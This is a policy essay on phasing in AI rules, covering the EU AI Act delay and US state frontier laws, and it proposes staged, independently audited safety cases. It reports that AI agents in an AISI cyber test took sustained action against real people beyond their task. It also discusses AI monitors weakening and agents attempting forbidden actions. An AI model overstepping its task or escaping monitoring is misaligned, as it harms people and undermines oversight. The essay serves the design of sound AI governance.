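The duties for general-purpose models began before harmonised standards were ready, and providers could follow a code of practice instead. Outside experts drafted the code in under a year. It was also late, but it came out in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. A step is easier to keep on schedule when it depends on fewer organisations. One body in Brussels, the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, while the high-risk rules need working authorities in 27 countries.

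The Commission proposed the high-risk delay on 19 November 2025 in a larger package on digital law. Legislators separated the AI changes and passed them quickly so that they would apply before August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament approved them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July.

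EU legislators gave AI companies the extra 16 months without conditions. In 2023, they had given medical device makers extra time only if the makers applied to a certifier and signed a contract with it. Legislators could have required AI companies to publish a list of their high-risk systems by the original deadline, since publishing a list needs no technical standard.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU has "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo objects that the requirements demand too much and that the amendment barely changed them. Supporters of the requirements could be just as worried, because opponents now have until December 2027 to get them rewritten.

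### A readiness trigger or a fixed date

The Commission had proposed a readiness trigger instead of fixed dates. The high-risk rules would start after it formally decided that standards and other compliance tools were available. Stand-alone systems would have had six months from that decision to comply, and systems in products would have had twelve (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The proposal also set long-stop dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, when the rules would apply even without a decision.

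Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both rejected the trigger. They kept the two long-stop dates and made them the only dates.

The rules therefore cannot start earlier under the adopted text than they would have under the Commission's version, and they may start later. If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027, the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied from 1 September 2027, three months before the fixed date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for those systems, because the long-stop date would have come first.

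The argument for the trigger is that it ties the start date to the standards, whose lateness caused the delay. Companies would not have to comply before they knew how, and the public would get the rules sooner if the standards came early. Legislators would also have less need for another emergency amendment.

The main argument for fixed dates is that companies can plan around them. Six months is a short time to redesign a product, document it and perhaps hire an outside assessor, and a company could not have known when those six months would begin. Parliament said it was postponing the rules "to prevent legal uncertainty".

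A trigger also gives influence to whoever controls it. The Commission would have faced lobbying over whether the standards were good enough, and companies with experts on the drafting committees could have gained time by drafting slowly. That danger is serious when there is no final deadline, as with the EU's abandoned plan for deeper audits of sustainability reports. Here the long-stop dates limited it. Slow drafting could have delayed the start until December 2027 at the latest, and companies got that delay anyway under the fixed date.

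Certainty is a fair reason to prefer the adopted version, which probably delayed compliance by a few months at most compared with the other version, since many standards were still unfinished in July 2026. But neither version requires anyone to finish them. Under the recitals, which are not binding, the Commission should have support ready "in due time". The amendment sets deadlines in August and September 2027 for some of the Commission's own guidance, but none for the standards. If the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

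### Systems already on the market

Article 111 of the Act sets the rules for AI that was on sale before a requirement began. The table follows the amended text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Already on the market or in use | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems for private users | Only after a significant change to the design |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
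| Parts of the EU's large databases, such as those for visas and borders | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models from before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video from before 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marking of their output by 2 December 2026 |

Only the first group's exemption has no end date. The Act's bans still apply to that group, but otherwise the exemption works like the grandfathering that protected old coal plants, and it likewise gives a company a reason not to change its product.

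The amendment's recitals also extend the relief to every unit of a "type and model" if the company lawfully sold at least one unit before the rules began. A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in October 2027 can still sell the tool to thousands of employers in 2030 without meeting any of the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 must meet them all.

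Under the original timetable, the first company would have had to comply from launch, because the cut-off was 2 August 2026. The delay moved the cut-off along with the start of the rules, so systems launched during those 16 months are permanently exempt if they remain unchanged. The change is larger for systems in products, whose cut-off moved two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, although their requirements were delayed by only one year.

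The number of systems that benefit will depend on how often companies redesign them and how strictly regulators interpret "significant". Companies revise much AI software every few months, so many systems may lose their protection quickly, but a credit-scoring model that works well could stay unchanged for years.

Legislators could have avoided this by keeping the old cut-off when they moved the start date. A system launched in 2027 would then have had to comply from December 2027. They did keep the 2030 deadline for public authorities, so that group's transition became shorter.

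Older general-purpose models have two years from the start of the duties to comply, with no permanent exemption. The amendment did not change that deadline. Developers usually replace these models within a year or two, so most can comply by retiring them, with little burden. The same reasoning supports a deadline for older systems under a safety case law, since few developers would still depend on a model several years old.

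### Colorado's delay and repeal

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, and it was due to take effect in February 2026. The law covered much the same uses as the EU's stand-alone group, including hiring, lending and housing. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The organisations using the systems also had to run risk-management programs and assess each system's impact.

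Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect. They failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that year, they agreed only to delay the start to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the new date, Polis signed a replacement.

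The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027. Organisations must tell people when they use AI in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the AI's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. The act replaces the state's earlier AI law and drops its requirements for risk programs and impact assessments. It also drops the duty of care, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes.

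Enforcement may not begin even on the new date. The AI company xAI has sued, and the court's stay on enforcement covers both the old law and the new one, according to the trade site LawFuel. The state must first finish its detailed rules. xAI then has 28 days to ask for an injunction, and the state can begin enforcement 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the state finishes its rules on 1 January 2027, xAI could file as late as 29 January, and nobody knows how long the judge will take to rule.

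The replacement is clearer and probably easier to enforce, and its notices may help more people than impact assessments that few would read. But legislators chose it without evidence about how the original worked. The long wait before the first deadline was meant for preparation but became a period for renegotiating the law, much as small companies' extensions did under section 404(b).

### California, New York and Illinois

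Three states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models, which all three define as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a company just below that line has an incentive to stay there to avoid them.

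| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 at the earliest |

California's SB 53 took effect only three months after the governor signed it, which was possible largely because the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. These frameworks describe how a company tests for dangerous abilities, which results would concern it, and how it would respond. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, which SB 53 does not require.

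The AI bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after signing and barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the ban with disclosure duties close to California's and moves the start to 1 January 2027. It also lets the state's new AI office add reporting and publication requirements without another vote by the legislature.

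The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to file a statement of who they are and who owns them from 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a report with each new model and to report incidents have no separate date, so they begin when the law takes effect, also on 1 January 2027. Only the framework and the audit have a 2028 date. Law firms have summarised these dates differently. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), for example, puts the start of transparency reporting in 2028.

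This leaves a gap in 2027, when large developers must summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their framework, a year before Illinois requires them to have a framework. In practice, California's law fills the gap because it already requires the same companies to have one.

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. It would need a published framework at once, and its audit duty would start on 1 April 2029. Companies that already qualify share the January 2028 deadline, while later entrants have their own, as newly listed companies do under section 404(b).

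The statute requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no date for finishing the first report. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The first public audit could therefore appear well after January 2028.

### How close the laws come to a safety case

None of these laws requires a developer to argue that its model is safe enough and then wait for an independent reviewer to accept the argument. California and New York require developers to publish a framework and a summary of the risk assessments for each new model. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it, but the company chooses the thresholds and the tests. Illinois also requires a check by someone other than the company.

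The Illinois audit resembles the audit of financial controls under section 404(b). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test how much each model helps with biological weapons and to hold back any that scores above a set level. The auditor has to check that the developer ran the test and acted on the result, but does not have to judge whether the test would detect a dangerous model or whether the level is sensible.

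The audit requirement still goes further than anything in the other two states. Auditors must have access to the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. They cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and their fee cannot depend on what they find. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The law also leaves the depth of the audit open. It refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which were not written for AI models, and does not specify whether the auditor must provide limited or reasonable assurance.

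The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains the nearest thing to a safety case. Companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, justifying why the remaining risks are acceptable and describing the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those are most of the parts of a safety case as Buhl and colleagues describe it. However, the AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released. Signing is also voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

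The EU's high-risk rules are closer to a checklist than to a safety case, since a provider shows that its system meets a list of requirements. For most stand-alone uses, the provider does the assessment itself. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, which may need an outside assessor.

### Federal override

Congress could end the state timetables. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. Members of Congress have since drafted other bills that would override at least some state rules, but none had become law by autumn 2026.

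Supporters of a single federal law can reasonably complain that state laws differ and overlap in ways that don't make models safer. Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York's 72-hour deadline for incidents differs from California's 15 days, even though legislators had aligned some of the main definitions. A developer also has to file separate statements and pay separate fees in New York and Illinois.

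The 2025 proposal would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Illinois law already offers a narrower solution, letting a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict on incident reports and also requires independent audits. New York accepts federal substitutes only for incident reporting. Congress could adopt a similar test to Illinois's and override a state requirement only where a federal one of similar strength is already in force.

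The timing of an override matters as much as its wording. If Congress passed one in 2027 without such a condition, developers would be released from framework duties they had followed since January 2026, though many would probably keep publishing frameworks. The Illinois audit requirement would end before any audit had started.

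## A schedule of rising evidence for AI safety cases

The Illinois audit is the only independent check in the state AI laws, and the statute doesn't specify how deep it must go. A law that required safety cases would have to specify the depth of checking and how it increases over time. None of the laws passed so far contains such a schedule, but researchers have developed many of its parts, including a scale for the depth of an AI audit and a forecast of when auditors could reach each level.

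### What can rise from stage to stage

A law can separately tighten the rules on what a safety case must cover, how directly the evidence must bear on the claim, who checks the case, how often the developer must renew it, and whether the regulator may reject it.

A first safety case might cover one system that the public can use. It would leave out unreleased versions, which companies sometimes run with fewer restrictions, and stolen copies, which a thief could run without any safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor can be right about a company's main product and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing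 a system. Later stages should therefore cover systems that a company uses only internally.

Evidence can be more or less direct. Suppose a developer claims that users cannot get around a system's safeguards. The weakest support is a signed statement that staff followed the testing procedure. The test results are better, and an outsider's attempts to break the safeguards are better still, provided the outsider tests the version customers use. Developers often change settings after a test, and a looser filter or a new tool can make a system much riskier.

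Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses nuclear regulation as a model to sketch how checks on AI companies and regulators' power to refuse permission could increase together. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval before starting. Before release, independent testers would join the company's own, and regulators could in time decide whether to authorise the system.

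Renewal can happen on a fixed schedule or in response to events. Brundage and colleagues would review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. Each new release or serious incident would prompt a separate review, and software would constantly monitor settings for changes. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case expires once further training uses more than 10 percent of the computing power used in the original training.

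Refusal is the step developers are most likely to resist, but the US government has already come close to it without a statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could release its Mythos-class models, and it also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this a de facto licensing scheme and points out that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A developer whose release the government blocks has no statutory standard to meet, so a power to refuse releases under published criteria might suit developers better.

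Tightening only one part of the schedule achieves little. A regulator with the power to refuse a safety case will rarely have grounds to use it if the only evidence is the company's own tests. Independent checking should therefore begin before the regulator gets that power, or at the same time.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The audit paper from January 2026 proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which extend the idea of limited and reasonable assurance to AI companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from demand for audits, and not all co-authors endorse every claim.

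| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions, with some safeguards off; a few internal documents | Some view of the model's inner workings; safety cases, samples of logs, staff interviews | All models and training data; authority to examine anything | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections |
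| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Completely new methods of evasion |
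| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Forecast readiness | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mostly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the tested version is the one in use, but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3 the auditor mostly drops that assumption. AAL-4 is for situations where even a small chance of cheating matters, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

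An AAL-1 auditor tests a system but does not normally see the company's safety case. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors check most or all of the case. Under a law that stopped at AAL-1, outsiders would therefore test the system but leave the safety case largely unexamined.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues stress that their estimates are very uncertain, but a $1 million AAL-2 audit would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. Even $5 million a year for a higher level would be 1 percent. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first skipped audit is also $1 million, so if audits there were this thorough, a company could save nearly as much by skipping one as it would risk in fines.

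Brundage and colleagues want audits of all frontier AI to reach at least AAL-1, and the most advanced companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. They call the levels preliminary sketches, so a statute should probably not cite them by name. It could instead list what an auditor must be able to see and what kinds of error the audit must be able to catch.

### How the forecasts have held up

The forecast for AAL-1 was likely to hold, since assessors had already run pilots. Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. That forecast is worth checking now that its date has passed.

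The methods were still unsettled by autumn. In October 2026 AISI wrote that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that it hoped to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. After the June restrictions, ARI wrote that an independent private assurance market did not yet exist. AVERI was planning audit pilots, which Brundage described in *The Launch of AVERI* as an attempt "to go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

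A skilled team might well manage an AAL-2 audit of one willing company. But a legal requirement would need several teams that can audit reluctant companies on demand, and there is little evidence that such teams exist in December 2026. This suggests that AAL-3 will probably also arrive later than the early 2027 forecast, which depended on large investments starting soon after January 2026.

Readiness can also decline. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of the work could resume. Pausing was right, but a law that relied on those evaluations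 would have had no results from them for several weeks, even though AISI is a government body with three years' experience.

### What should start the next stage

A law can tie the next stage to a date, to what a model can do, or to whether auditors are ready.

A fixed date lets everyone plan, but nobody can predict which AI systems will exist when it arrives. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted that its releases were still speeding up. Earlier that year, Google had released four of its fast, cheap Flash models in 106 days, while the flagship its chief executive had promised for June had still not come out in September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

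If those rates lasted a year, Google would release about 30 models at the faster rate or 14 at the slower. A law that advanced one stage each January would apply the same stage to all of them. In 2024 Belfield expected companies to do frontier training runs only once or twice a year. That estimate may still be roughly right for the largest runs, since a company can build several products from one run, but it is far too low for releases.

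The same pace makes it hard to audit every release. If each AAL-2 audit took three months, a company with 30 releases a year would have seven or eight audits under way at all times, at a cost of at least $30 million a year. A workable law would let a group of related models share a safety case and require a new one when a model can do something the others cannot.

A capability trigger is attractive because it ties the required proof to the danger. But as Belfield explains, developers and governments often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Most laws therefore use computing power as a substitute, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The substitute becomes less accurate as developers learn to do more with the same amount of computing power.

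The developer's own tests can also understate a model's ability. Suppose the next stage begins at a score of 50 on some test, and the developer's staff reach 45 with ordinary effort, while a more determined tester might reach 58. The developer has no reason to try harder, and AAL-1 audits are weakest at finding this kind of hidden ability. An outside tester with enough time and access would have to measure it.

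Readiness has two weaknesses as a trigger, although it seems the most reasonable one because a requirement that nobody can fulfil only produces bad audits. First, few people will train as auditors for a requirement that starts only once enough auditors exist. The Pentagon's assessor shortage showed how postponing a requirement can worsen the shortage that caused the delay. Second, developers would have some control over the trigger, because auditors can practise the deeper levels only inside companies that let them in.

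ARI proposes that the government do the checking at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops. This would break the circle but require a larger public agency. Brundage and colleagues also want outside groups to publish figures on audit capacity at least every quarter, which would make it harder to declare auditors unready without evidence. EU legislators rejected a readiness trigger for the AI Act, largely so that companies could plan.

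The triggers work better together. A fixed date can set the latest start of a stage, and a capability test can start the stage earlier for a particular system. Readiness should affect what a developer may do with the system in the meantime, but not when the stage starts.

### Whether proof gets easier with time

Most phase-ins rely on compliance getting easier over time, as it often does. Carmakers learned to build catalytic converters, and audits of financial controls became cheaper after the first years. But some of the evidence in an AI safety case may be getting harder to produce.

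A developer might argue that its system is safe because the company would notice and stop any forbidden action. That argument depends on monitors, which are often other AI systems that read what an agent does and the reasoning it writes down. AISI, which tests new models before release, announced on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The underlying research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

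AISI had warned of this in May. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and concluded that the foundations of current AI oversight will probably erode unless developers act. Taylor notes in a summary that safety cases draw their evidence from the same foundations, and that the methods that might replace them are not yet mature.

Suppose a company's AI agents attempt 1,000 forbidden actions a year. In 2028 its monitors catch 99 percent and miss 10. By 2030 the company uses a more capable agent that is harder to monitor, and the same monitors catch 90 percent and miss 100. The company's evidence of safety is now much weaker, even though the legal standard is the same and the company is no less careful.

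If this happens, the usual argument for delay is much weaker. A law that postpones independent checks until 2030 would start them when the proof is harder to produce. Auditors would also lack earlier measurements, so they could not tell how far the monitors had declined.

The trend could still change. Developers can choose to keep their models' reasoning readable, as the May report recommends, and methods for directly inspecting a model's inner workings may improve. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, though they add that higher stakes may require more testing and cancel the saving. But the simplest argument in a safety case, that a system is too weak to do serious harm, stops being valid as systems improve. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities. It seems wiser for a law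 to assume that proving safety will get harder.

A statute should avoid specifying how developers must prove safety. If a 2028 law required developers to monitor their systems' written reasoning, a developer could still comply in 2031 even if that monitoring had become much weaker evidence. The law could instead set how confident the reviewer must be, and require each developer to list the properties its argument relies on and forecast how long they will last. Taylor recommends such forecasts so that safety arguments do not "silently expire". Brundage and colleagues would go further and have an audit's conclusion lapse or drop a level automatically when one of its stated assumptions fails.

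### A three-stage schedule, as an illustration

The following schedule is invented, including its dates, thresholds and test numbers, and only shows how the parts fit together. At each stage, the company must provide stronger evidence for the same claim: if an AI agent working inside the company tries to do something forbidden, the company will stop it before it causes serious damage.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
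|---|---|---|---|
| Latest start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2031 |
| Starts earlier for | No system | A system that can finish half of a set of week-long engineering tasks unaided | A system that can finish half of a set of month-long engineering tasks unaided |
| Evidence for the claim | The developer stages 300 forbidden actions, and its monitors catch them all | An auditor stages 3,000 that the developer has not seen, on the system as the company uses it | An auditor runs unannounced tests throughout the year and checks that no agent works outside the monitors |
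| Who checks | The regulator's own staff read the case | An independent auditor, at about AAL-2 | Several auditors with standing access, at about AAL-3 |
| Renewal | Each new model or substantial update | Also once a year, and when an assumption fails | Continuous |
| Regulator's power | To return an incomplete case and publish its questions | To refuse a case if the auditor found a serious gap that the developer has not closed | To refuse any case that does not convince it |

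A developer would file its safety case before deploying an agent internally or to customers. An outside evaluator would test the agent on the engineering tasks after training ended. "A week" and "a month" refer to the time a skilled engineer would need to complete the task.

The test numbers come from a simple calculation. If the monitors miss one forbidden action in 100, the chance that they catch 300 in a row is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. Catching all 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that they miss fewer than one in 100. Similarly, a test in which they catch all 3,000 supports a limit of one in 1,000.

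The calculation holds only for forbidden actions like the staged ones. Developer staff who design both the tests and the monitors will tend to overlook the same things in both, so the Stage 2 auditor writes new tests. The auditor runs them on the system in daily use because a monitor that works in the laboratory may be switched off or set more loosely in a busy engineering team. Stage 3 allows for a company that might hide something, so the auditor looks for agents that the monitors do not cover.

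For example, a developer might train three systems. The first, completed in April 2028, fails most of the week-long tasks, so it needs only a Stage 1 case. The second, completed in September 2028, passes half of them, so Stage 2 applies immediately, four months before the general date. The third, completed in May 2030, passes half of the month-long tasks and needs a Stage 3 case eight months before that stage's general date. A smaller, cheaper version of any of these systems could share the original's case if an auditor confirmed that it was no more capable and ran under the same monitors.

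The September 2028 audit might take until the following spring, or longer if no auditor is free. Meanwhile, the developer could use the agent under a narrower claim, for example by keeping it away from the computers that hold the developer's models and monitoring software, where a forbidden action would do the most damage. The developer would then have less to prove. An auditor shortage would prolong these limits, which gives the developer a reason to book early and to support the training of more auditors.

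One weakness of this schedule is that agents may pass the week-long tasks well before 2029, which would cut Stage 1 to a few months for the companies that matter most. Another is that Stage 3 assumes AAL-3 audits will exist by 2031 at the latest, four years after the forecast date. If a system needed one in 2030 and nobody could perform it, the developer would be stuck with a restricted agent for a long time and would press legislators hard to relax the rule.

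### Whether early cases give false comfort

The Stage 1 case is the weakest, and some critics would say it is worse than nothing. The developer writes it, no independent auditor tests its claims, and the regulator can send it back only if something is missing. Employees, customers and legislators may still take its filing with a government office as a sign that somebody has judged the system safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases drew this criticism in other industries long before AI, because a good one is hard to write and hard to review. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft reassured the people responsible for the aircraft while a fire hazard went unnoticed.

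Feakins and colleagues are concerned that AI developers and researchers have not agreed on which hazards a safety case must address, or on who should decide. Frontier AI also lacks established standards like those from which aviation and nuclear engineers derive safety requirements. One published example uses test results to support a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but does not explain why those results are enough. Feakins and colleagues add that the argument for using safety cases in AI rests on their record in other industries. If AI developers leave out the methods behind that record, it is weak evidence that safety cases will work for AI.

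These are strong criticisms of existing safety cases but a weaker argument against asking for them. Feakins and colleagues want to improve safety cases rather than abandon them. They suggest that developers log hazards from the start of development and record what they did about each one. Such a log would fit Stage 1 well because it needs no auditor and is hard to reconstruct convincingly after the system is finished.

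Supporters of early filing reply that regulators learn from poor cases. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start producing and sharing safety cases now, and want both developers and governments to build the capacity to review them. If five developers each filed a case for the claim about forbidden actions, a regulator could see which hazards one listed and the others missed. Britain's offshore regulator learned from its first batch of cases in much this way.

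But the offshore regulator reviewed those cases closely and could stop a platform from operating after a fixed date. In Stage 1, an understaffed regulator could let the cases pile up unread, leaving developers little reason to improve them. The reply therefore depends on funding reviewers at least as much as on requiring developers to file. The regulator should also have a deadline for its questions and should publish them with a summary of the case.

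Labelling would reduce the false comfort too. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level of assurance, and a Stage 1 case could carry a plain statement that nobody outside the company has tested its claims. Some readers would ignore the label, but the company would find it harder to present the filing as an approval.

To find out how misleading the early cases are, the regulator could also give one or two developers a year a full AAL-2 audit during Stage 1 and compare the auditor's findings with the developer's own conclusions. This would show what kinds of mistakes developers make when they judge their own systems, though there are too few large developers to give a reliable error rate. If the audits kept finding serious gaps, legislators would have a good reason to bring Stage 2 forward.

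## Rules that stop a deferral from becoming an exemption

Once a law sets a date for independent review, some developers will ask for more time, and a few will have good reasons. A legislature can allow more time without losing the review if the law sets the terms for extensions in advance. The sample clauses below, including their dates and numbers, are invented. They are for a law that requires large AI developers to have an independent auditor check their safety cases from 1 January 2029, as in Stage 2 of the schedule above.

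### Making the relief run out

> A developer's extra time ends on the date in its notice, and the full requirement then applies. Postponements, waivers, reduced fines and easier tests all count as extra time, and a developer may have at most 18 months in total.

Under this clause, the strict rule returns if nobody acts, so a developer that wants more relief has to obtain it. The 1970 car emission limits worked this way because each suspension expired unless Congress voted to change it. An end date achieves little without a limit on the total length of the deferral. The SEC's deferrals for small companies all had end dates, but the SEC kept postponing them. The EU kept to its two-year cap on postponing its bank trading rules, but the European Commission then softened the rules under a separate power. The clause therefore counts easier tests as additional deferral time.

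Legislators can also renew temporary relief so often that renewal becomes routine. Congress created the research tax credit as a temporary measure in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015.

Systems already in use need an end date too.

> A system that went on the market before 1 January 2029 may stay in use without review until 1 January 2030, or until its developer substantially updates it, whichever comes first.

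Britain set a date by which existing oil platforms had to comply, but Article 111 of the EU's AI Act sets none for older high-risk systems in private hands. The release cut-off for a deferral should be a calendar date that does not move when the rules are postponed. In the EU, postponement enlarged the group that escapes the rules. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a compliance deadline does little, because other people can go on running their copies. Such a model therefore needs its review before release.

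Only a three-member panel may grant extra time. Members serve fixed terms and may not work for the regulator or any developer. If the panel has not decided within 60 days, the developer gets no extra time.

The SEC itself ruled on requests for delay while senators and business groups pressed it to grant them. None of the schemes in earlier sections gave this decision to a separate body, so there is little precedent for doing so. The Clean Air Act of 1970 came closest, because a suspension depended partly on a National Academy of Sciences study. In the United States, the GAO could advise on requests but not decide them, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress cannot give the job of carrying out laws to an official it can remove, such as the head of the GAO. A president could also leave the seats on a separate panel empty. Every request would then fail, and developers would soon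 ask Congress to abolish the panel.

### Making developers earn it

> The panel may grant extra time only to a developer that, by 1 July 2028, has filed a complete draft of its safety case and given an auditor access to the system. To keep the extra time, the developer must close half of the auditor's open questions by 1 July 2029.

This copies the criteria railroads had to meet for their last two years. The second milestone avoids a gap in the medical device extension, which set no milestones after manufacturers signed a contract. Milestones fail when a developer can meet them without doing the work, for example with a draft that has all its headings but little content, or when meeting them depends on someone else. If no auditor is free, a developer that can prove it asked all of them should not lose its place.

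During the extra time, the developer must publish its own safety case, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and keep the system away from the computers that hold its models and monitoring software.

An interim duty reduces the harm from delay and gives firms practice, as the interim car limits of 1975 did. But it may come to look sufficient, as limited assurance did in Europe. The last part of the clause guards against that by restricting something the developer wants to do, which gives the developer a reason to finish the review.

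### Limiting who gets it

> Extra time belongs to one named developer and one named system. Nobody may grant it to a group.

A shared deadline gives every firm it covers the same reason to lobby for an extension. Granting deferrals to named firms instead would be unworkable with thousands of small companies, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026, Institute for Security and Technology) puts the number of frontier developers at about five. If all five asked for more time on the same grounds, the panel would in effect be deciding for the whole industry, and the requirement itself would probably be at fault.

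A company might also restart its deferral period by moving a system into a new subsidiary. Georgiev calls a similar effect regulatory "de-seasoning" when a business as large as GE Vernova counts as new because it has separated from its parent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with this by adding a developer's affiliates to its totals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, it is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

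> The law covers any developer that has annual revenue above $500 million, spends more than $300 million a year on AI, or has a system that an outside tester finds can finish half of a set of week-long engineering tasks.

Thresholds for company size should be joined by "or", so that meeting either one is enough to trigger the duties. The FRONTIER Act joins them with "and". A large frontier developer must have earned more than $50 million over three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI. A company that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would escape the bill's framework and audit duties, even if its model were as capable as any competitor's. The thresholds are otherwise well designed, because they look back over 36 months and so are much harder to manipulate than a share price on a single day.

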